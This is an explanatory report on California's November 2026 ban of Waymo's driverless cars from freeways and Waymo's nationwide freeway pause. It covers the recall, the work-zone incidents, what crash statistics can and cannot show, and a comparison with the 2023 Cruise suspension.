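# How Waymo's November 2026 freeway pause affects robotaxi regulation and expansion outside California

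## The California ban and the nationwide pause

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis (driverless cars for hire) in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and other American cities. On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other US markets. Both decisions became public on 17 November, and the cars continued to operate on city streets.

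Waymo was planning services in London, Tokyo and Toronto at the time. How much the California DMV's decision should matter to regulators in those cities or in other US states depends on what the DMV found and how much of the pause was Waymo's own choice.

### How California licenses a car with no driver

Engineers and regulators classify self-driving systems on a scale from the standards body SAE International, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4, meaning they can operate without a human driver within certain limits. A Level 3 car may still need the person in the driver's seat to take over. Draft rules from the California DMV count Levels 3, 4 and 5 as autonomous and exclude driver-assistance systems that need a human to monitor the driving.

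A Level 4 system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its manufacturer designed it to drive. A company applying to put self-driving cars on California's roads has to identify this domain in its application and go back to the DMV before extending it to new areas. Narrowing the domain is easier. In the domain statement it filed in August 2026, Waymo (2026) noted that it may adjust its operating parameters, so it can take its cars off a road without being ordered to.

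Two state agencies share the licensing, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), a letter approving an expansion of the service. The DMV decides whether self-driving cars may use public roads, and it issues a deployment permit once it is satisfied that they pose no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The commission regulates the carrying of passengers. To charge fares for driverless rides, a company must hold the DMV's deployment permit, insure the cars and write a passenger safety plan, covering matters such as how riders find the right car, how they reach a human during the trip and what happens if someone hostile approaches.

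The DMV also issues testing permits, including one for testing with nobody at the wheel. When it gave Waymo a deployment permit in September 2021, the California DMV (2021) explained that a testing permit limits what a company may earn from the public while validating its technology, whereas a deployment permit lets the company sell the service. Waymo holds both kinds, which matters for the scope of the November decision.

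Since then the service has grown in steps, with the DMV approving each step before the California Public Utilities Commission did. The commission approved fares for driverless rides in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County in August 2023, in parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula in 2024, and in San José in 2025. In November 2025 the DMV approved further portions of Northern and Southern California and a new vehicle, the Ojai. The commission gave its approval on 14 August 2026, three months before the freeway ban. San Diego's transit agency had protested, partly because it wanted local governments to have a say. Commission staff replied that the DMV is responsible for judging whether the cars drive safely.

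The DMV, which is legally responsible for judging the driving, acted in November. The commission did not have to act for the freeway rides to stop, because its permission to charge fares depends on the DMV's permission to drive.

The DMV had rarely used its powers against a manufacturer. In a 2026 analysis, a California State Assembly committee counted only two such actions since the state first authorised self-driving cars; the best-known case is the 2023 suspension of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. New state rules approved in April 2026 gave the department broader enforcement tools, Sierra Daily News reported, and let local emergency officials declare temporary zones that self-driving cars must leave or avoid.

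### Freeway rides, and the recall of June 2026

Waymo drove on California's freeways for years before it sold rides on them. The California Public Utilities Commission's undated notice *CPUC Approves New Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Service Under Pilot Program* already allowed Waymo's driverless test cars on roads with speed limits of up to 65 miles per hour, at any hour. Public freeway rides began on 12 November 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025), no other company in the country had offered driverless rides on highways. The rides went first to people who had opted in to new features.

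Freeway access makes robotaxis useful for different kinds of trips. Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) gave the examples of riding to Phoenix's airport and from downtown Los Angeles to Culver City. On the day of that announcement, Waymo also opened service along the whole Peninsula from San Francisco to San José. It said freeway rides would come to Austin and Atlanta later. Trips to San Francisco's airport started in January 2026.

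The trouble with construction zones began that spring, earlier than most press accounts say. Waymo later gave a chronology to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that oversees vehicle safety and recalls. That filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), dates the first event to 11 April, when a Waymo in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone. Five more such events followed in Phoenix on 19 April. An internal safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had introduced measures to improve awareness of closures.

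Then, on 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing off a lane and into freeway lanes with active construction. A passenger, Elliot Slade, posted a video the next day, probably from one of those cars. SFist (2026) quoted his description of the car speeding up among construction trucks while police chased it: "Genuinely thought we were about to die." The safety committee met on 19 May and restricted freeway driving again. This was the first publicly known pause, and it covered Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami.

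Waymo gave the federal agency two explanations for what had gone wrong. In some cases the software may not have recognised the construction zone. In others it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", and crossed the line of cones to get away from them. Better recognition alone would not fix the second fault, so the new software was meant to give work zones more weight against other hazards as well as spot them more reliably. It was also meant to slow the car down when it might be in one, and to respond better to emergency vehicles, though only "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone". Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and to let remote staff help more when a car entered a work zone.

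The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all of those that could drive on freeways without a driver. Waymo updated them between 16 and 29 June. It gave 25 June as the date of the first return to freeways, a month before the public heard about any return. The June driving may have been without paying riders, since the NHTSA filing refers only to "freeway operations". Public rides resumed on 29 July, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026). Phoenix went first, and a company spokesperson promised a return in the Bay Area and Los Angeles within days, according to *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026). The pause lasted about ten weeks, from the committee's decision in May to the return of public rides.

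### Burlingame and Interstate 280

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo encountered a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, and video of the incident spread widely. In a traffic break, police cars weave across the lanes to slow the traffic behind them, usually because of a crash or an obstacle ahead. *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) describes the Waymo trying to get past two California Highway Patrol cars in the fast lane, then trying to steer around an officer who swerved in front of it. Barmann wondered whether Waymos recognise police whose lights are not flashing.

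The DMV based its case mainly on construction zones, although the video drew more attention. Department spokesperson Jonathan Groveman mentioned both incidents, but ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reported that he cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" as the reason for finding that Waymo's driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety". He added that similar incidents had occurred on 18 May.

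The recurrence matters because in May Waymo could respond with a software update, and the DMV let it come back. By November the updated cars had been carrying passengers on freeways for about three months, and three of them still drove into a closure. The DMV noted that this happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Neither the DMV nor Waymo gave a cause in its public statement, so it is hard to tell whether the June remedy failed to fix the problem it targeted or the cars entered the closure in a new way, as had happened between April and May.

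The traffic break appears to be a separate problem. The published descriptions do not place it in a construction zone, and the recall had improved the response to emergency vehicles only for cars that detected they might be in one. A car with the full June remedy working as intended could still have misjudged two patrol cars on an open stretch of freeway.

Waymo answered that the encounters on US 101 had involved no injuries or collisions, and called them "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. That description understates the problem, since Waymo's recall filing lists thirteen entries into freeway construction zones between 11 April and 18 May, and Burlingame brings the total to at least sixteen. The company's crash statistics are much better than this record would suggest, but they count crashes rather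 than entries into construction zones.

### What the DMV barred and what it left alone

The freeway restriction took effect on 11 November. MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reported that the DMV added a condition to Waymo's deployment permit and its permit for driverless testing. The DMV did not suspend or revoke Waymo's permits. Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) quoted Groveman as saying that the order keeps Waymo from "operating or testing its driverless vehicles on all California freeways".

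Because the condition applies to both permits, Waymo cannot keep running cars on freeways with no one at the wheel by classifying the driving as testing. It can still send cars onto freeways with an employee at the wheel, and it told reporters that it would continue freeway testing with what it calls trained autonomous specialists. This lets Waymo try out a fix on freeways before asking the DMV to accept it.

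Rides on city streets continue in California and elsewhere. Waymo reported a total of more than half a million trips a week. The pause affects longer trips. Barmann noted that San Francisco riders could no longer take a Waymo to the airport. In Los Angeles, where the service area had expanded to Long Beach, Santa Clarita, Anaheim and Irvine, MyNewsLA expected slower trips for riders whose routes normally use a freeway.

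The restriction has no end date and stays until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action. MyNewsLA reported that Waymo must show that its cars recognise and safely handle work zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the roads they are designed for. The DMV will then review the measures, and the restriction will stay if the department finds that deficiencies remain or if new information shows that the hazard continues.

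This condition requires more than fixing the fault that led to the ban. The finding was about construction zones, but the condition also covers emergency vehicles, which includes the Interstate 280 episode, and "other" situations, which could include a great deal. The DMV's public description of the condition contains no required mileage, pass rate or named test, so Waymo has no public target, and a regulator elsewhere who wanted to adopt California's standard would have a list of abilities without a stated way to measure them. Potter reported that the DMV has not given a timeline either.

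### The pause outside California

Waymo itself decided to pause freeway rides nationwide. A company spokesperson told the Associated Press that the pause took effect on 11 November, the same day as the California ban. It became public on 17 November, when the DMV emailed reporters about the ban. Neither Waymo nor the DMV had made a public announcement in the six days between.

The pause stopped freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Austin was not among the markets paused in May, which suggests that Waymo had extended freeway rides to a new city after the recall. Most of Waymo's markets had no freeway rides. Waymo counted 13 operating areas on 17 November, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. In other reports from that week, Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways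 amid "imminent hazard" warning*, gave the number as 15 cities, and Potter gave it as 15 metropolitan areas.

Waymo told the Associated Press that it had "temporarily restricted commercial freeway rides" wherever it offered them. In a statement printed by MyNewsLA, it said it had restricted "freeway operations" in its other markets "to evaluate our performance". Only the first wording would leave room for driverless cars without paying riders on freeways in Arizona, Texas or Florida. In California, the DMV has barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways with or without paying riders.

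The DMV's authority covers only California. Waymo needs its agreement to return driverless cars to freeways there, but the company can end its own pause in Phoenix, Miami or Austin whenever it judges the cars ready, unless a regulator there intervenes. It started with Phoenix in July and could do so again. It might also prefer to wait, because returning to Arizona freeways while the DMV still considered the same driving an imminent hazard would be awkward to explain. Waymo has not said which it will do. It says it is working with the DMV "and other state officials" to resume, and it has not announced a challenge to the DMV's finding.

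The pause was still in force on 20 November, when Anderson (2026) reported on it in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*. By early December, there was no news of an end to the pause, an appeal or a return to freeways in any of the five markets.

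## What the crash figures and the work-zone failures each show

When the DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an imminent hazard, Waymo was publishing figures in which its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The DMV and Waymo can both be right, because Waymo's figures cover crashes, mostly on city streets, while the DMV acted mainly on cars that drove into closed freeway lanes without hitting anything. Regulators in other states and countries can weigh the same two kinds of evidence.

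### The comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 82 percent fewer crashes that injured someone than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 95 percent fewer that caused a serious injury or a death. Those reductions amount to 841 and 55 crashes. Together, the figures imply about 183 injury crashes for Waymo against 1,024 for human drivers, and about 3 serious ones against 58.

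Waymo's crash figures come from reports that NHTSA requires from every operator of self-driving cars under its Standing General Order. The comparison figures for human drivers come from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32 percent of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crowded districts have more crashes. The resulting human benchmark ranges from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

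Even without the adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo would have about 74 percent fewer injury crashes, and the serious-injury comparison does not use that adjustment. A study led by the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a review of research on driverless crash rates, cites an earlier peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's researchers that found an 80 percent lower injury rate over 7.1 million miles.

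The benchmark doesn't account for the time of day, which probably works against Waymo. *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026) reported that Waymo's fleet does about four times as large a share of its driving overnight as the average human driver. Human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. are at least twice the average. The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less on city streets is therefore strong.

The crash evidence is much weaker for freeways, because the human benchmark excludes them. Waymo says it has only "limited miles on freeways" and will publish separate results once it has enough. It does not say how many of the 271.3 million miles were on freeways. The share is probably small, since public freeway rides began only in November 2025, stopped in May and never covered every city. The figures also end on 30 June, a month before those rides resumed, so they don't cover the updated cars' freeway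 trips with passengers.

The city results may not apply to freeways, either. Nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo avoided were collisions between vehicles at intersections, where it had 15 crashes against an expected 404. Adding crashes with pedestrians and cyclists brings the share to almost two-thirds. Freeways have no ordinary intersections and few pedestrians or cyclists. Waymo had 48 percent fewer rear-end crashes than expected, a type that can easily happen on a freeway. That count includes crashes in which another vehicle hit the Waymo.

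Human drivers are also safer on freeways. Awan reported that across the 50 most populous US urban areas, the fatal crash rate is 2.3 times higher on surface streets than on freeways. A robotaxi therefore has to beat a lower human crash rate on freeways, where there are fewer of the crashes it is best at avoiding.

### How many miles a death rate needs

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because its cars have not driven enough miles for one to be statistically meaningful.

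Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles and nobody has died. If its true death rate were *r* per mile, the expected number of deaths would be *r* × *n*, and the chance of seeing none would be e^(−*rn*). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below *r*, the fleet must drive far enough to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

*n* = −ln(0.05) / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) gives the same formula for any level of confidence. The formula became well known in the debate about self-driving cars through *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 analysis for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives about 275 million miles without a death. The rate has hardly changed since. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026)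 puts it at 1.10 for 2025, which gives 272 million miles.

Waymo's total in June was just short of the required 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths at all. A single death raises it to about 435 million. Meeting the requirement would also show only that the fleet's death rate is no worse than that of human drivers. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) summarizes RAND's finding that showing a death rate 20 percent better than human drivers' would take 11 billion miles. The same test for injuries, which are far more common, takes 161 million. Waymo can therefore make a strong claim about injuries but not yet about deaths.

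The requirement is even higher for freeways, because human drivers kill fewer people per mile there. NHTSA estimates that 4,636 of the 36,640 people killed on US roads in 2025 died on interstate highways. If interstates carry about a quarter of American traffic, the rate is roughly 0.56 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3/*r* is about 540 million miles. The traffic share is a rough assumption, but it implies that other roads are 2.3 times as deadly per mile as interstates, the same ratio that Waymo's researchers found between surface streets and freeways in large urban areas.

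So Waymo would need about 540 million driverless freeway miles without a death, and by June it had driven half that distance on all roads combined. For some time, a regulator in Arizona or Britain will not be able to tell from mileage alone whether Waymo's freeway driving is as safe as a human's in terms of deaths.

Other evidence can reduce the number of miles needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows that 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, could be enough for someone already 90 percent confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers. That confidence has to come from evidence other than road driving, such as the system's design or simulation. Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it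 replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

The same method can also require more miles than RAND's if we start with less confidence in the cars. Waymo's cars kept driving into closed lanes after a software fix, which is a good reason for less confidence.

### Why a work-zone entry leaves no trace

The Standing General Order covers crashes. Waymo (2025) explained in notes to its data that, since June 2025, an operator must report a crash without injuries if it causes more than $1,000 of damage. Below that amount, the operator must report it if only one vehicle was involved or if the self-driving car struck another vehicle or an object. If a car drives between the cones and past a construction crew without touching anything, the operator has nothing to report under the order.

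Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers fewer kinds of crashes than the order, because it includes only those in which something made contact with the Waymo. If a construction truck swerved to avoid a Waymo and hit a barrier, Waymo might have to report the crash, but the comparison would exclude it. Waymo has a fair reason for this, since police records do not count untouched vehicles in human drivers' crashes either. Still, the method leaves out the kind of harm that a car in the wrong place is likely to cause. Delays to emergency services are also hard to find in the federal data. thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* mentions a report that a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin.

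An average over 271 million miles is poorly suited to finding a fault that appears in one uncommon situation. Thirteen Waymo cars entered freeway work zones in under six weeks in April and May. If each had injured someone, it would have been a scandal, but Waymo's injury crashes through June would have risen only from about 183 to 196, or from 82 percent fewer than human drivers to 81 percent fewer.

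Waymo responded to the ban by saying that nobody was hurt. That matters because it may mean the cars still avoid people and machinery after misreading a closure, but there have been too few incidents to show this. Even if all sixteen known work-zone entries from April to November ended without harm, the chance of harm in each entry could still be as high as 17 percent, at 95 percent confidence, by the same kind of calculation as for deaths. Sixteen also overstates the number of independent cases, because several cars entered the same work zone within a short time, under the same conditions.

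The data on human drivers are incomplete too, because people who drive into closed lanes without hitting anything leave no crash report. The crash records behind Waymo's benchmark therefore cannot show whether its cars do this more or less often than human drivers. That makes it harder to apply a regulatory standard that refers to human driving, as Britain's does. The DMV did not need the comparison because it based its finding on the recurrence.

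### A fault that every car shares

Waymo's cars share their driving software, so if one mistakes a closed lane for an open one, others arriving at the same cones may well do the same. This happened with seven cars on 18 May and three near Burlingame in November. When a human driver misreads cones, the mistake is weak evidence about the next driver, because drivers differ in eyesight, habits and experience.

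Mileage is less informative about a fault that all the cars share. The usual statistics, including the ones Waymo uses for its margins of error, treat crashes as separate events that happen at a steady average rate. This is reasonable for ordinary collisions, which have many different causes, but less so for a software flaw that appears only when the cars encounter a particular arrangement of cones, and then affects several of them in one night. A fleet can drive a hundred million miles without encountering that arrangement, and those miles don't show how the cars will handle it. The danger also grows with the fleet, since more cars pass each closure.

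It also changes the remedy. Police can fine a careless driver, or a court can take away one person's licence, without stopping anyone else from driving. A regulator that finds a software fault can't fix the problem by removing only the cars that showed it. Waymo's recall in June covered every car that could use freeways, although only thirteen had entered work zones. This best explains why the DMV restricted the whole fleet after an incident involving three cars.

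A large advantage of shared software is that a repair reaches every car. Waymo updated the entire recalled fleet in two weeks, and nobody could retrain several thousand human drivers that fast. But an update can spread a new fault just as quickly, and the updated cars no longer run quite the same software as the cars in the safety record.

### Reimer's objections

Bryan Reimer, a research scientist who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab, raised this last problem when Sataua (2026) asked him about the ban for *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*. He pointed out that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so it is hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that an earlier version drove.

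Waymo answers this on its safety page, though it was writing about the statistics in general, not replying to Reimer. It says the service has grown so fast that recent miles make up most of the total, and that splitting the miles by software version would leave too few in each group for a meaningful comparison. It adds that researchers who study features such as automatic emergency braking also group products from several manufacturers. Waymo decides whether a new version is safe enough to release through a separate internal process that tests every candidate against a set of criteria.

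This is a good answer for city driving. A reduction of 82 percent over hundreds of millions of miles, with similar results in five metropolitan areas, is unlikely to disappear with the next update. Reimer's argument is stronger for freeways. The relevant software dates from June, when the published figures end, and internal testing before that release did not prevent three updated cars from driving into a closure.

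Reimer also thinks matching human drivers is only a starting point, because people expect a machine to do better than a person. "If you're going to expand, it's gotta be magnitudes safer," he told Sataua. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The twentyfold reduction Waymo reports in serious-injury crashes would meet that standard, but an 82 percent reduction in injury crashes, a factor of between five and six, would not. Reimer did not name a number, so a regulator that wanted a stricter standard would have to choose one and decide which kind of crash it applies to.

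He also objected to calling the cars autonomous, since remote staff help them when they run into problems. Waymo responds to this common criticism by citing an outside audit that found its remote assistance in line with industry practice. His objection has some merit in work zones, because the June remedy gave remote staff a larger role in helping cars that had entered one. A regulator judging that remedy would have to examine the staff and their procedures as well as the software.

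No other safety researcher appears to have commented publicly on the ban by early December, though some had discussed Waymo's statistics before it. David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, praised the company for publishing detailed crash and mileage data and hoped its competitors would do the same. Feng Guo, a professor of statistics at Virginia Tech, wrote in July that "meaningful safety assessment must be context-specific", meaning that it should account for differences between regions, types of road and times of day.

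Waymo does not treat the crash figures as proof that its cars are safe enough. It says on its safety page that the figures measure the effect of past driving, and that it uses its internal release process to decide whether a system is ready. A regulator who accepted Guo's advice would want to know how many freeway miles the current software has driven and what share of work zones the cars passed through correctly, but the safety page gives neither number.

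## Cruise in 2023: an earlier California suspension that ended launches abroad

In October 2023, the California DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' (GM) self-driving subsidiary, while the company was preparing to launch robotaxi services in Dubai and Tokyo. Neither service opened. But the Tokyo plan continued for more than a year after the suspension and ended only when GM stopped funding robotaxis, so it is unclear how much the suspension contributed to the outcome.

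### The collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise braked, struck her and stopped. It then moved off and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet, causing serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause. Exponent concluded that the Cruise car had tracked the pedestrian correctly and that the Nissan had caused the first impact by throwing her in front of the Cruise car. The software then misclassified that impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the car did not detect that it was already in the outermost lane.

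The car's programming allowed it to move as much as 100 feet, according to the blogger Dan Luu's notes on the law firm Quinn Emanuel's review for Cruise. It stopped early because one wheel was spinning on the pedestrian's leg, and the car treated the difference in wheel speeds as a failed sensor.

### What Cruise told the DMV

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. At the meeting with the DMV and the California Highway Patrol, Cruise's staff played a 45-second video that included the dragging, over a poor internet connection, but did not mention it aloud. They expected the officials to see it for themselves and ask questions. That afternoon, San Francisco's police, fire and transit officials watched the same video without technical trouble, noticed the dragging and asked about it. This supports Cruise's claim that it was willing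 to show the footage, but it also shows how much the DMV missed because nobody described the video.

The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It asked for a fuller video on 10 October and received it on 13 October. Three days later, the DMV told Cruise that it did not believe it had seen the whole video at the first meeting.

On 24 October 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds: the cars were not safe for public operation, Cruise had misrepresented safety information, its conduct made the testing an unreasonable risk, and public safety required an immediate suspension. The DMV set no end date for the suspension but let Cruise keep its permit for testing with a safety driver.

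Quinn Emanuel called the suspension "a direct result of a proverbial self-inflicted wound", blaming the way Cruise's leaders had dealt with regulators. That probably understates the role of the cars' driving. Only one of the DMV's four grounds was explicitly about misrepresentation, and in August 2023, before the collision, the department had persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet after its cars blocked emergency responders and one collided with a fire engine.

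The evidence that Cruise meant to mislead anyone differs between its oral briefings and its written reports to NHTSA. Quinn Emanuel found no proof of intent in the briefings. Cruise's first crash report left out the dragging, although NHTSA had already received a video. The ten-day report, filed by a paralegal whom nobody had told to add the dragging, also omitted it. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a federal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. It did so under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold back a charge while the company meets certain conditions.

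### The halt spreads across the United States

The DMV's order covered only California, but Cruise stopped its driverless rides nationwide. In mid-November it also stopped US trips with a safety driver, and it eventually stopped manual driving too. It recalled 950 cars and updated their software to correct how they responded to a crash. Its chief executive left, and nine other people left in December, including leaders from its legal, government affairs and safety teams.

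Cruise's penalties were small, totaling about $2.1 million. The company agreed to pay $500,000 in the criminal case. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete crash reports (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*), and the California Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500 (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*). Mathews (2024), in *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise*, put Cruise's cost to GM in 2024 at $1.3 billion, so the penalties equaled little more than half a day of spending.

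The lost time hurt Cruise far more. The company spent most of 2024 gradually returning to the roads with little revenue, and it never regained a California permit to operate without a human driver.

### Tokyo and Dubai carry on

Five days before the suspension, Honda (2023) announced a plan with GM and Cruise for a driverless service in central Tokyo. The service was to use the Cruise Origin, a six-seater with no steering wheel or driver's seat, starting with dozens of cars in early 2026 and growing to 500. The companies had signed a memorandum of understanding but still needed regulatory approval and a joint venture, which they hoped to form in the first half of 2024.

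Dubai's commitment to Cruise was older and firmer. In April 2021, its Roads and Transport Authority signed an agreement that made Cruise the city's only robotaxi provider until 2029, with up to 4,000 cars by 2030, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed attends signing of agreement between RTA and Cruise*. The authority's technical team also took Cruise rides in San Francisco, which strengthened its confidence in the company, according to Dubai Media Office's *RTA and Cruise begin supervised autonomous testing on Dubai roads*.

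Yet Cruise was still testing on public roads in Dubai and Japan in November 2023, after it had taken even its supervised cars off American roads, according to Reuters' *Cruise testing continues in Japan, Dubai, even as vehicles parked in US* (2023). The foreign cars were identical to the American ones. When Reuters asked why they were safe enough for Japan and Dubai, a spokesman answered, "That's the decision we made." Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, thought the company owed a better explanation, since a safety driver does not make a self-driving car perfectly safe. He cited the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 with a driver on board.

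In December 2023 Dubai's crown prince took a demonstration ride in a Cruise car with a safety driver. Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed goes on first test ride* described the ride as a step towards a public service, and the city still intended to invite selected residents to try the cars. In April 2024, six months after the suspension, Honda's *Autonomous Taxi Service in Tokyo in Early 2026* (2024) also still gave the original start date.

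This is weaker evidence of foreign regulators' independence than it may seem. Cruise's cars in both countries had safety drivers, and California had also let Cruise keep its permit for testing with them. Officials in Tokyo and Dubai never had to decide whether to let Cruise carry passengers without a driver after California had found its cars unsafe.

### GM stops paying

GM dropped the Origin, the vehicle planned for Tokyo, during 2024, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. Then, on 10 December, GM (2024) announced that it would no longer fund robotaxis, which left the Tokyo plan without funding. It blamed an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to expand the business, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. Cruise's engineers would work on driver assistance for the cars GM sells.

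Honda's American subsidiary responded that the company would reassess the Tokyo project and might cancel it, according to The Star's *GM abandons robotaxi operations derailed by accident* (2024). Just Auto reported Honda's withdrawal two days after GM's announcement. The timing suggests that GM's decision was the direct cause, since Honda had kept the plan through nearly fourteen months of suspension.

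GM gave financial reasons for withdrawing, and there is good evidence that they were sincere. It had put more than $10 billion into Cruise, most of it before the collision. Richard Bishop, a consultant who follows the industry, told Mathews that Cruise could have built a large fleet and brought in revenue, but that profits big enough to matter to GM were "just way out there with a lot of uncertainty". Ford and Volkswagen had also abandoned expensive robotaxi projects, though the DMV had suspended neither. GM also withdrew after Cruise's lowest point, when the company was resuming operations, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*.

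But the suspension made those finances worse by removing Cruise's revenue while most of its costs continued. Competitors also advanced while GM dealt with the investigations, according to Sowetan's *GM's Cruise exit underscores challenges of scaling robotaxis* (2024). Some of the competition that GM complained about therefore resulted from the delay. CleanTechnica (2024) reported that GM's finance chief, Paul Jacobson, told investors the company had been reassessing its self-driving strategy "over the past year", so the review took place in the aftermath of the suspension.

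The suspension therefore probably hastened GM's exit and may have tipped the decision, but cost alone could have led GM to leave later. The suspension directly ended only Cruise's driverless operations in California. Cruise chose to extend the halt to the rest of the country, and the federal penalties followed from its crash reports. The foreign launches failed because they depended on GM, which no longer wanted the business.

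### Who took over in Dubai

Dubai kept its target of making a quarter of all journeys self-driving by 2030 and found other suppliers. In April 2025 it announced partnerships with Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, and with Uber and the Chinese company WeRide, according to Dubai Media Office's *RTA Expands Global Partnerships to Operate Autonomous Taxis in Dubai*. Middle East AI News' *RTA, Uber & WeRide partner to create Dubai robotaxi services* observed that, after its exclusive deal with Cruise, the city now seemed to prefer several suppliers.

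Apollo Go received Dubai's first permit for testing without a safety driver in January 2026 and began commercial service in March (Xia, 2026, *Letter from Mideast*). Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Taxi Company and Baidu’s Apollo Go Launch Fully Driverless Commercial Ride-Hailing* gives a first-year fleet of 50, with more than 1,000 planned over the next few years. Cruise had intended to start in 2023, so Dubai's driverless service began about three years later than planned, with a different company.

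Another Chinese company, Pony.ai, was preparing to launch there later in 2026. It was the only other manufacturer the DMV had acted against by that June. One of its test cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California in 2021, and the DMV withdrew the company's driverless permit. Pony.ai moved its operations out of the state and continued in China. Its later expansion shows that losing a California permit does not necessarily end a company's plans abroad, but Pony.ai had a large home market outside California's authority, and Waymo has no such market outside the United States.

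### How November 2026 differs

The Cruise collision left a pedestrian seriously injured, while Waymo reported no injuries at Burlingame. That difference makes it easier for officials elsewhere to wait for more evidence.

The DMV also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, whereas its published reasons for restricting Waymo concern only how the cars drove. That difference could matter a great deal to regulators abroad, because they rely on the company for much of the proof that a software fault is fixed, and a company that has withheld information is harder to believe. Cruise updated its software within weeks of the collision but did not get its driverless permits back.

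Cruise lost permission for all driverless driving in California and eventually chose to park its whole American fleet, whereas Waymo lost permission only for freeways and chose to pause only its freeway rides.

The narrower order partly reflects a change in the law. In 2023 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it had to negotiate the August fleet reduction. Since April 2026 it has been able to restrict a company by road type, area, weather, hours or fleet size. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), prepared for a hearing five months before the Waymo order, compared these powers with the voluntary steps Cruise had taken. The DMV could not have ordered a freeway restriction in 2023, so its choice of one for Waymo does not by itself prove that it considered Waymo's problem milder than Cruise's.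 But a road-type restriction would have done little about Cruise's fault, which could occur after a collision on any street.

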